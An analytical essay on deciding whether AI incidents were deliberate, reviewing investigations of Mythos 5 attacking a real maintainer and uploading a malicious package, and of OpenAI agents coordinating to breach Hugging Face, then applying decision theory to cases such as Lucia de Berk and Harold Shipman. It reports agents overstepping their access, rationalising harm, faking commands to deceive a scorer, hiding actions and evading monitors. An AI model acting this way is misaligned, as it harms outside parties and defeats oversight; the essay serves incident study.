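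The institute's own mistakes contributed to the agents' misbehavior. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise within the rules, and nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. However, agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", as if the designers of the exercise had invented them. The institute's early analysis found "a mixed picture" on whether Mythos 5 believed these people were invented.

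### Replaying the attack with better information

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at UK AISI (2026) tested whether that belief explained the attack. In long runs, software replaces the older part of the transcript with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with another program imitating the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

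A simple mistake about whether the maintainer was real is a poor explanation for Mythos 5's attack, because the clarifications did not stop it. With more than about four of them, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs, counting runs in which it only prepared further steps. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25. Mythos 5 mostly obeyed an explicit order, but the information that a real person would suffer made no visible difference.

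It is harder to say that Mythos 5 knew it was doing harm. One copy answered the question and a separate copy attacked, and only the first had to think about the maintainer. Between 11% and 57% of attacking runs, depending on the model, contained any reasoning about harm to real people. Kimi K2 Thinking had also judged its own cheating differently depending on how researchers asked. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore describe Mythos 5's statements and behaviour as inconsistent, which they think could mean that its safety training carries over less well to long, difficult tasks.

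The result also depends on what the models are asked. Six of the seven models in the comparison often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. When the researchers instead asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour.

### Invalid reasons for a convenient conclusion

Mythos 5 often gave reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers counted how often it gave each of 15 types of reason that they considered clearly invalid. In 90% of its responses, Mythos 5 cited a file in the maintainer's project that contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. In 34%, it argued that the exercise must be solvable, so the maintainer must be part of it. That argument is circular, because it assumes that attacking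 the maintainer was the intended solution.

All the invalid reasons supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. The researchers see this as "motivated reasoning", in which the model favours whatever conclusion lets it finish its task. But because the maintainer was real, a model needed invalid reasons only if it reached the wrong conclusion, so honest confusion would have looked just as one-sided. A fairer test would include simulated maintainers, to see whether the model also makes bad arguments that they are real.

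A comparison between models is more convincing. Mythos 5 gave more invalid reasons than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. As the task went on, it also said more often that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence did not support this.

To check whether the incident was a one-off, the researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7% and Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, in 0.3%. The improvement in Mythos 5.1 may not be real, because Anthropic's newer models suspected much more often that their conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it correctly stated that the results it was getting were fabricated.

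### Anthropic's parallel assessment

Anthropic studied four other incidents, all in exercises built by one outside partner. According to its prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public repository of Python software, and 15 outside computers installed it.

On July 30, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept referring to the internet as a simulation. Anthropic later regretted making such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

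To test that belief, Anthropic showed each piece of output from the incident in isolation to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems, but only 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the incident were followed by a clear judgment of that kind. Some of this gap is reasonable, because the original prompt, which the copies did not see, had ruled out internet access. But a sincere belief should have weakened as the evidence accumulated, whereas Mythos 5 became less willing to acknowledge real-world effects after it committed to the upload.

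Anthropic also replayed the moment before that commitment. When it added signs of a real system, Mythos 5 wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%. The model still went ahead about 45% of the time, roughly as often as it did without those signs.

Both organisations therefore concluded that Mythos 5 reasoned in ways that let it continue its task, and that a belief that it was in a simulation did not adequately explain the attacks. This conclusion places the conduct between an honest mistake and knowing defiance. Anthropic calls the conduct reckless, meaning that the model kept trying to solve its task even when this could cause harm.

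The reviews differ on what would have stopped the behavior. When Anthropic inserted a line stating that a host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated alternative. UK AISI's clarifications had no such effect. This may be because Anthropic's line came immediately before the model's next action, while UK AISI's clarifications were part of a long summary. Anthropic found that a reminder of the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing in the transcript, but in only 40% when it was three turns back.

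The reviews also differ on the role of training. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured models that reason their way to convenient conclusions, but they had no access to the training data. Anthropic had access and found examples of biased reasoning, but these did not become more common during training. It could not identify a single root cause.

Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and reports that in its own four incidents Claude never tried to hide its actions or coordinate with other agents. In UK AISI's exercise, however, the same model hid what it had done and left instructions for other agents.

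Anthropic's other cases show how misleading a single transcript can be. An internal research model stopped attacking once it recognised a real company's name, but when Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original stop is weak evidence of good judgement. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the attack was authorised. It went ahead much less often when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack, which makes a mistake about permission more plausible in its case, although it had made almost no effort to check.

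### What Anthropic's transcript searches reveal about base rates

Anthropic found its first three incidents by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. In August, while gathering files for METR, staff noticed that the search had missed another set of transcripts from runs with internet access, and they found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for traces of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

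Those four incidents involved seven runs, or one in 69 million transcripts. That figure is nearly useless as a base rate for hacking exercises, because most of the transcripts come from situations where Claude had little opportunity to attack anyone. Among the 141,000 transcripts in the original search, there were six such runs, or one in 23,500. In UK AISI's exercises, where the agents had open internet access and no filters, the rate was one in 12. A reviewer with a suspicious transcript needs the rate for runs with similar tasks and access.

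The large search gives some reason to think Anthropic has not overlooked hundreds of similar attacks, but finding four known cases is a weak test. A search that catches only 47% of incidents would still find all four about once in 20 attempts. Staff also already knew about these four. A better test would be to plant invented incidents among the transcripts and count how many the search misses.

The reviewing model could also be too trusting. Anthropic found that some of its monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. The first scan looked for internet access and would have missed a model that deliberately failed an offline test, so its results can't be used to estimate the base rate of sandbagging.

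UK AISI has also searched its own records, and had scanned about 40,000 old transcripts by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

The largest incident involved Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. In early July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. Each agent was supposed to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an improvised message board and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

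METR found that, days before the break-in, the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. They therefore did not need to attack anyone to get the answers. This is evidence against the explanation given at the time, when Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reported that the agents meant to steal the answers to the test.

The agents' messages point to another motive. They had read the ExploitGym paper and believed the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. They hoped that records of other runs on Hugging Face would show how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. METR concludes that this motive was more important than stealing answers. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check, so the agents could have submitted the flag and passed.

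OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) nevertheless names looking up solutions online as "a primary driver". It also describes agents that continued the attack long after they had the flag because of what they believed about the scorer. The two accounts are compatible if agents first left the test to look for solutions, then stayed outside it because of a check they believed the scorer would make.

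OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these impossible tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with impossible tasks may simply have had more time to find the board, but METR's reading of their reasoning suggests that they were looking for a way to pass without solving the task.

The evidence of knowing misconduct is much stronger here than for Mythos 5. One agent described the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. A few refused, one of them because the attack was "clearly unethical", so at least some agents could recognise the problem. More than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board joined in, but some may have been confused about who could give permission. One agent stopped because it had no authority to harm a real company, then resumed when another agent posted "GO".

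The agents also tried to falsify their own records. About 7% of the transcripts METR reviewed contained faked commands, the problem Angulo and colleagues mention. In the reasoning METR saw, the agents always meant to deceive the automated scorer, never a human. All the fakes METR found were small tests, but more skilful ones would have been harder to find.

### Warnings that OpenAI passed over

According to OpenAI's technical report, agents began leaving messages for one another on May 12. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped.

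On July 4, the agents' activity brought down the software that hosted the board. Staff found that an intruder had gained administrator access. They rebuilt the software and resumed the tests on July 7, and the agents had a new board by the next day. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for the response had not recognised the significance of the messages. They treated the intrusion as a security problem and closed the hole, but the agents still had impossible tasks and a reason to look for another way out.

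OpenAI writes in its summary that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in its technical report that they "could have". *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critical commentary, objects to the weaker word. The difference matters because "could" describes a missed opportunity without admitting that staff failed to do something they ought to have done. The case for "should" is strongest for June 27, when staff had already connected the alert to the agents and the board.

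### The limits on METR's access

Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and spoke with nine researchers. They received about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, which they believe cover the vast majority of the relevant activity. OpenAI set the review period as June 26 to July 13, which excluded the warnings in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The investigation also did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or how training had produced the behaviour.

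According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks investigators should be able to run every model involved and search its training data. At OpenAI, investigators could not run the main model because the company had blocked access to it after the incident. They could read the agents' reasoning, but they could not test whether the agents would still attack under different circumstances.

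METR's reviewers had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case it described how an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR warned that its picture of the agents may be too charitable as a result, and could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied.

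OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report and allowed at most thirty direct quotations of the agents' reasoning. METR states that, except where it says otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions is missing. But it also admits that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators affected its judgement calls in drafting. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, blamed OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation.

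### The dispute over "rogue" agents

News coverage often called the agents "rogue". Critics object that this word blames the software and hides the decisions of the people who ran it. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance. Managers had let a highly persistent model run without the usual safeguards, on tasks that were sometimes impossible, and the tests had resumed after a serious intrusion.

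OpenAI's own findings support the critics. Its existing monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but they were not running on these tests. The company also found that adding ChatGPT's standard software and instructions could make its models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure.

Poor safeguards explain why the agents were able to attack Hugging Face, but not why they tried, since some agents refused under the same conditions. In UK AISI's exercises, Mythos 5 misbehaved far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer that repaired only its safeguards would still have a model that might attack the next time one failed. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic accepts both kinds of cause for the UK AISI incident.

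The reply justifies investigating the agents' motives, but "rogue" is a misleading word for the agents. It suggests that they broke with their training, but OpenAI trained its research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. During one of the training runs for that model, complex cheating became more common and the training reinforced it. If the agents' motives came from their training, evidence that they acted deliberately makes the company more responsible.

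### How the reviews compare

| Review | Main evidence on intent | Alternatives examined | Independence | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Järviniemi and colleagues | Replays with edited summaries, direct questions, 100 simulated scenarios | Belief in a simulation; lack of ability | UK AISI studied its own test and shared findings with Anthropic | "Likely" motivated reasoning; its origin in training is a hypothesis |
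| Anthropic | Edited replays, direct questions, internal activity | Belief in a simulation; confusion about permission | The developer studied its own models; METR has agreed to review the incidents | Confident of biased reasoning and recklessness; no root cause |
| METR | Agents' reasoning and messages | Theft of answers; ignorance of the rules | Outside investigators, with scope and redactions controlled by OpenAI | "Preliminary" answers |
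| OpenAI | Agents' reasoning, system logs, training records | Several contributing causes, without ruling out any | The developer studied its own models and consulted outside experts | Firm about events; tentative about the effects of training |

UK AISI and Anthropic had better methods than METR because they could change what Mythos 5 knew and observe the effect. But METR had an easier question, and its conclusion about motive is more convincing than anything the other two could establish about Mythos 5. That conclusion is based on the agents' actions as well as their explanations, since they attacked Hugging Face even though they already had the flags. Telling the same agents that the scorer checked only the flag would test METR's conclusion. If it is right, they should submit the flag and leave Hugging Face alone. METR could not run this test without access to the main model.

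## The costs of blaming intent too readily and too slowly

Most investigations end with a probability of tampering, and someone then has to decide what to do about it. For version 2's 21-point fall, the probability was about 4%. Whether that is enough to act on depends on how much harm a false accusation would do compared with missing real tampering.

### The probability at which to act

Let p be the probability of tampering. Acting on the suspicion when nobody tampered costs C_false, and failing to act when somebody did costs C_miss. On average, acting costs (1 − p) × C_false and doing nothing costs p × C_miss. Acting is therefore cheaper when

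p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a false alarm and a miss are equally bad, the threshold for blaming intent is a 50% probability of tampering. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1%. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold for a conviction is 10/11, or about 91%.

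C_miss includes only the harm that the response would have prevented. Saving the logs, for example, prevents the loss of evidence but doesn't stop anyone from releasing a dangerous model. Each response therefore has its own threshold, as these invented figures show.

| Response | Cost if nobody tampered | Harm prevented if somebody did | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save all logs and files | 1 | 200 | 0.5% |
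| Re-run and re-score the test | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |
| Quietly suspend one person's access | 500 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Publicly accuse one person | 10,000 | 500 | 95% |

At a 4% probability of tampering, the developer should save the logs and re-run the test, without suspending anyone's access or damaging anyone's reputation. Suppose the developer then finds an unexplained change to the test's files in the saved logs, and that 60% of tamperers would leave such a change, while 1% of untampered runs also contain one. The probability of tampering rises to 71%. That justifies suspending somebody's access if only one person could have made the change. If five people could have made it and nothing distinguishes them, the probability for each is 14%, which is too low to suspend anyone.

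Some decisions depend on the probability that the measured score is too low for any reason, not just because of tampering. Version 2 needs extra safeguards if its true score is above the limit, whatever lowered the measured score. In the calculation that gave a 4% probability of tampering, tampering and measurement faults together caused 52% of such drops. If needless safeguards cost 300 and missing ones cost 2,000, safeguards are worth adding when the probability that they are needed is above 13%, so the developer should add them until it knows more.

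Estimates of the harm from either mistake are guesses, and the harm falls on different people. A delayed release hurts the developer, while the public bears much of the harm from a dangerous release and an employee bears most of the harm from a false accusation. A company that considers only the harm to itself will accuse employees too readily and won't delay products often enough.

### The conviction of Lucia de Berk

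In 2003, a Dutch court convicted Lucia de Berk, a paediatric nurse, of four murders and three attempted murders. An appeal the next year raised the number of murder convictions to seven. Green and colleagues recount that her hospital had suspected her for months because of gossip about her difficult childhood and striking personality. When a child in her care died suddenly, the hospital immediately called the death unexpected. Officials then classed eight more deaths or resuscitations on her shifts as suspicious, and investigators linked her to others at two hospitals where she had worked before.

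A criminologist told the court that chance would produce so many incidents on a nurse's shifts only once in 342 million times. He calculated this figure by multiplying three p-values, one per hospital. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if only chance is involved. Multiplying p-values exaggerates the evidence because the product shrinks with every hospital added. A nurse with an average p-value of 0.5 at each of 20 hospitals would have a product of about one in a million.

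Fisher's method, a standard way of combining p-values, changes 1 in 342 million to about 1 in 1.6 million. The model was also unrealistic and the data were biased. Statisticians who objected to both argued that the real probability might have been as high as 1 in 25.

De Berk may have been present at more deaths because she was a good nurse. A conscientious nurse arrives early, leaves late and checks patients often, so more deaths are discovered during her shifts. Deaths on de Berk's ward rose after she qualified for harder work, but around the same time managers had started moving babies with genetic birth defects from intensive care to her ward.

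The suspicion also affected how investigators interpreted the other evidence. De Berk had written in her diary about "a very great secret" on a day when a patient died, and they took this as sinister. They also had toxicology results for two patients, but these were weak evidence of poisoning. A court acquitted her in 2010, seven years after the first conviction.

An American judge had been more cautious in 1988. Jane Bolding, an intensive-care nurse, had been the main nurse on duty during 57 cardiac arrests, while no other nurse had more than five in comparable periods. An expert put the probability of this happening by chance at 1 in 100 trillion. The judge acquitted Bolding because the numbers showed she was present but didn't connect her to a criminal act. She had reportedly confessed to two killings during a 23-hour interrogation, but the court excluded the confession as illegally coerced.

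### How a suspicion can produce its own evidence

Green and colleagues argue that an investigation can go wrong when somebody decides which deaths to count, before anyone calculates a probability. A reviewer who knows which nurse was on duty may call an ambiguous death suspicious if it was the suspect and natural if it was someone else, so the count partly reflects the suspicion it was meant to test.

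One worked example covers 45 shifts over 15 days, with 16 suspicious deaths. A nurse works mostly mornings, when more patients on the ward die.

| | Shifts | Deaths, fair sorting | Deaths, biased sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse on duty, morning | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Nurse on duty, other shifts | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Nurse off duty, morning | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Nurse off duty, other shifts | 28 | 4 | 3 |

With fair sorting, eight deaths fall in the nurse's ten shifts and eight in the other 35, which appears to implicate the nurse (p = 0.015). But allowing for the higher death rate in the morning raises the p-value to 0.30, so there is no real evidence of a nurse effect.

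The biased reviewers judge only four deaths differently. They call two more suspicious when the nurse was on duty and two fewer when the nurse was away. Even after allowing for the morning effect, p is now 0.027, below the usual 5% threshold. An analyst who also didn't allow for the morning effect would get 0.0006.

A second example shows how bias can magnify a real change. Deaths on a ward double from 100 to 200 a year because the patients are sicker or there are fewer staff, and a new nurse happens to arrive at the same time. If reviewers always found 10% of deaths suspicious, they would count 10 suspicious deaths a year before the nurse arrived and 20 afterwards. If bias leads them to find 5% suspicious before and 15% afterwards, they count 5 and 30, and the nurse seems to have caused a sixfold rise in suspicious deaths.

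The same could happen to version 2, which failed 118 tasks, while version 1 failed 76. Suppose a fair reader would find something odd in 10% of any model's failed transcripts, which is about 12 for version 2 and 8 for version 1. A reader who suspects version 2 might instead flag 15% of its failures and 5% of version 1's, or about 18 and 4.

Experiments suggest that background information can sway experts' judgments. Green and colleagues cite a study in which forensic pathologists were more likely to call a fictional child's death a homicide if the child was black and in the care of the mother's boyfriend than if the child was white and in the care of a grandmother. Other pathologists defended this by arguing that such information is relevant. That defence is harder to make for fingerprint examiners, who were less likely to report a match when told that the suspect had a solid alibi.

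### Reviewers who do not know who was on duty

Telling people about bias or urging them to be fair does not reliably prevent it. Green and colleagues therefore recommend blinding, which means withholding potentially biasing facts from specialists until they have recorded their conclusions. A lead investigator knows the whole case and passes on only what each specialist needs. For example, a toxicologist learns how a blood sample was collected, but not whether the suspect had access to the patient.

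American forensic pathologists have strongly opposed blinding in their routine work. They argue that any part of the context might matter and that only a pathologist can tell which parts do. Green and colleagues reply that the court will consider the suspicion against the nurse anyway. If it has already influenced the pathologist, the court counts it twice. Under Bayes' rule, a fact that should multiply the odds of guilt by 5 can then multiply them by as much as 25.

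They also want advisers from outside the institution. Hospital managers may find it easier to believe in one bad employee than to accept that their own staffing decisions caused deaths, and police often depend on those managers to explain how the ward works. An AI developer that investigates its own test has the same conflict of interest, so the people who built the grader should not decide whether it was at fault.

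In an AI incident review, the lead investigator could remove model names, scores, dates and staff names from the transcripts, then mix the suspicious ones with ordinary ones from similar runs. At least two reviewers would judge each transcript against written criteria and record their verdicts before learning which ones were suspicious. Their verdicts on the ordinary transcripts would also give a false positive rate. If reviewers see signs of sabotage in 12% of the ordinary transcripts, seeing them in 12% of the suspicious ones is not evidence of sabotage.

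AI reviewers are easy to blind, because each transcript can go to a fresh copy that hasn't been told about the accusation. Blinding a review of intent is harder, because reviewers need to know what the model had been told, and its writing style may reveal which model it is. Reviewers could first judge blind whether the model departed from its instructions, and see the rest of the case only when they consider why.

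Blinding also can't correct a bad standard of comparison. In another case that Green and colleagues describe, a nurse received a life sentence after a pathologist found more potassium in a dead patient's eye than expected. The expected level came from an unrepresentative sample, and the pathologist had given no margin of error. Blinding would not have fixed either problem. A proper analysis later showed that the measurement was within the margin of error, and the nurse was acquitted at a second trial.

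### Harold Shipman

Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, is the standard example of suspicion that came too late. A court convicted him in 2000 of murdering 15 patients, and investigators suspected he had killed as many as 250. Other doctors had noticed how many of his patients were dying, but a police investigation in 1998 found too little evidence to charge him. The police later learned that somebody had altered patients' wills in his favour. They then found that he had given healthy patients lethal doses of sedatives and changed their medical records to make them appear ill.

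The statistician David Spiegelhalter and colleagues argued in 2003 that routine monitoring of death rates would have raised the alarm years earlier and saved lives. But most of the doctors such monitoring flags will be innocent. A system that monitored 30,000 doctors and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 each year would flag 30 innocent doctors annually, and in most years it would flag no murderers.

Suppose a flagged doctor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a killer. Arresting every flagged doctor would be intolerable, but a confidential check of records and prescriptions needs far less evidence. If a check does one unit of harm to an innocent doctor and prevents 10,000 units when the doctor is guilty, it is justified whenever the chance of guilt is above about 0.01%. The flagged doctor's chance is 0.1%, ten times that threshold. So even though such murders are too rare to convict a nurse like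 de Berk on numbers alone, a doctor like Shipman is still worth checking.

The check would also have had to go beyond Shipman's own notes, because a reviewer who relied on them would have read about sick patients who died. Similarly, a reviewer of an AI incident may read a transcript that the model was able to edit.

### The review of Lucy Letby's convictions

Lucy Letby, a former neonatal nurse, is serving 15 whole-life terms for murdering seven babies and attempting to murder seven others at the Countess of Chester Hospital in England. Her convictions stand, but the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which can send possible miscarriages of justice back to the appeal court, is reviewing them. According to Hits Radio's *‘One specific aspect’ of Lucy Letby convictions being looked at*, the commission told London's Metropolitan Police on July 17, 2026 to look into one aspect of the original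 investigation. The police opened a formal investigation on August 21. Officers are reportedly examining an email from a key prosecution witness that differs from his evidence.

In November, Letby's lawyers asked for an urgent review of her convictions. IBTimes UK's *Lucy Letby Convictions Face Review Call After Expert Witness Disclosure Concerns* (2026) reports that they cited clinical safety concerns involving a prosecution expert, and an alleged failure to disclose information.

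A public inquiry has criticised the hospital for acting too slowly. In a report published on September 15, the judge who led it described a "complete failure at all levels" to protect the babies, according to CBS News' *Some of nurse Lucy Letby's baby killings could have been prevented*. The inquiry took the convictions as its starting point, so its criticism depends on them. Until the review ends, the case is not a safe example of blaming intent either too readily or too slowly.

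### What followed Kramnik's accusations

Vladimir Kramnik started several disputes, including the one over Nakamura's 46 games. In July 2026, FIDE's ethics commission ruled on his statements and posts about other players, chiefly David Navara and the late Daniel Naroditsky. It held him responsible for bullying, psychological abuse and false or unjustified public accusations, among other breaches. It dismissed charges of dishonesty and of damaging FIDE's reputation because the evidence did not meet the required standard of proof.

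The commission banned him from FIDE competitions and official roles for two years, with the second year suspended, and ordered him to do 12 months of unpaid service to the chess community. The commission could not assess his method of detecting cheats because it had never received a full description.

ABC News' *Chess federation suspends former world champion who accused Naroditsky of cheating* (2026) reports that Kramnik called the verdict unlawful and said he would fight it "to the very end". He appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which scheduled a hearing for December 4, 2026, according to RIA Novosti's *Стала известна дата слушаний в CAS по апелляции Крамника на решение FIDE* (2026). He has also said he is suing FIDE in Lausanne for about $675,000.

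Naroditsky, who denied cheating, said in a livestream that the accusations had left him feeling that "if I start doing well, people assume the worst of intentions". That assumption is mistaken because a strong honest player should also do well, so good results barely help distinguish cheating from skill. It also leaves the accused player with no way to recover, because bad results would look like a sign that the cheating had stopped.

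FIDE's rules require people to report suspicions through a confidential procedure. A confidential report does little harm to an innocent player, so it needs far less evidence than a public accusation. This works only if someone investigates the reports. Otherwise, people with good evidence may feel they have to go public, and a heavy punishment for doing so could deter them from speaking at all.

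### Costs peculiar to AI

A wrong diagnosis leads to the wrong repair. If a developer decides that version 2 was sandbagging when the grader was rejecting flags with underscores, it will retrain the model instead of fixing the grader, and the bug will lower version 3's score too. If the retraining also penalises reasoning that looks like scheming, the model may learn to leave such reasoning out, and investigators will have less evidence to read next time. Failing to recognise intent leaves the motive in place, as happened when OpenAI treated its agents' intrusion as an ordinary security problem.

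False alarms also take up reviewers' time. Suppose that 100 of a million transcripts contain sabotage. A sensitive monitor catches 90 of them but flags 1% of the rest, for a total of about 10,100 flags. A stricter monitor catches only 60 but flags 0.05% of the rest, for a total of about 560. If each flag takes 15 minutes to review, reviewers can read all of the stricter monitor's flags in 140 hours and find all 60 cases it caught. In the same time, they could read only one in 18 of the sensitive monitor's flags and would find about five cases.

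AI reviewers reduce the human time needed to check flagged transcripts, which favours using a sensitive monitor. Anthropic's search for past incidents flagged 9.2 million transcripts. At five minutes each, people would have needed several centuries of working time to read them. But AI reviewers that accept innocent explanations too readily will also dismiss real cases.

Sensational warnings can make later ones less believable. Suppose a lab announces 90% of real incidents and 1% of harmless oddities. An announcement then multiplies the odds of a real incident by 90, so a listener who thought a real incident was 1% likely should now think it 48% likely. If the lab starts announcing 10% of harmless oddities because they attract attention, the same announcement multiplies the odds by only 9, and the listener should think a real incident is only 8% likely. The lab's evidence may be as good as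 before, but people who only hear the announcement can't know that.

Headlines about models that fight to survive can harm the credibility of AI warnings when later experiments trace much of the behaviour to unclear instructions. How much harm such stories have already done is uncertain. Labs can limit it by publishing the alarming transcript with the rate of the behaviour, the exact prompt and the innocent explanations they tested.

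A saboteur who stays in place can act again. Suppose that each tampered release does as much harm as one false alarm, and that the developer has a 20% chance of catching the saboteur at each release. A developer that ignores a correct first suspicion should then expect about five tampered releases instead of one, so it should act when the probability of sabotage exceeds 17%, rather than 50%. The potential harm is greater still if the saboteur is a model, because thousands of copies may share the same tendency.

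Mistakenly restricting a model is easier to undo than mistakenly sacking a person. A developer can pause version 2, take away its access to the test's files and restore everything a week later. The developer can therefore restrict a model on weaker evidence than it would need against an employee. But this also makes the model convenient to blame, and an employee who damaged the test would benefit if everyone investigated the model instead.

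### Malice and incompetence

Hanlon's razor advises people never to attribute to malice what incompetence adequately explains. Bayes' rule supports this advice when incompetence explains the evidence about as well as malice does. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so the conclusion depends on the base rates, and mistakes are usually far more common than sabotage. In the calculation for version 2, faults caused 1,000 such drops for every 80 caused by tampering. The maxim also counteracts a tendency psychologists know well, which is to blame bad events on bad people and overlook the circumstances.

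The maxim still claims too much. Odds of 80 to 1,000 mean a probability of about 7%, which is enough to justify saving the logs, but "never" implies that saving them is unnecessary. The maxim also offers only malice and incompetence as explanations, and deaths can rise on a ward without either if it has started to take sicker babies.

The maxim becomes dangerous when somebody can exploit it. If reviewers excuse everything that looks like a mistake, a careful saboteur will disguise the sabotage as an ordinary bug, and reviewers won't be able to tell the two apart from the evidence. Excusing apparent mistakes also makes tampering safer, and so probably more common, which weakens the base-rate argument for the maxim. In the invented example, if tampering became as common as faults, it would cause eight drops for every five caused by faults.

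The maxim therefore works best when nobody gains from an apparent accident, or when the suspect could not have expected anyone to apply the maxim. It is least reliable for a test that decides whether a model is released, because people and models with a stake in the score may know how reviewers treat apparent bugs.

A developer can protect itself by fully investigating some apparent accidents at random, however innocent they look. Suppose a saboteur gains G if nobody investigates and loses L if somebody does, and every investigation finds the truth. Sabotage stops being worthwhile when the share of accidents that the developer investigates exceeds

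G / (G + L)

If a model loses nine times as much by being caught as it gains by succeeding, investigating a little more than 10% of apparent accidents is enough to deter sabotage. If only half of the investigations find the truth, the developer has to investigate more than 20%. This would not deter a model that doesn't care about being caught, but random investigations would still expose some of its sabotage and let the developer estimate how often apparent accidents are deliberate.
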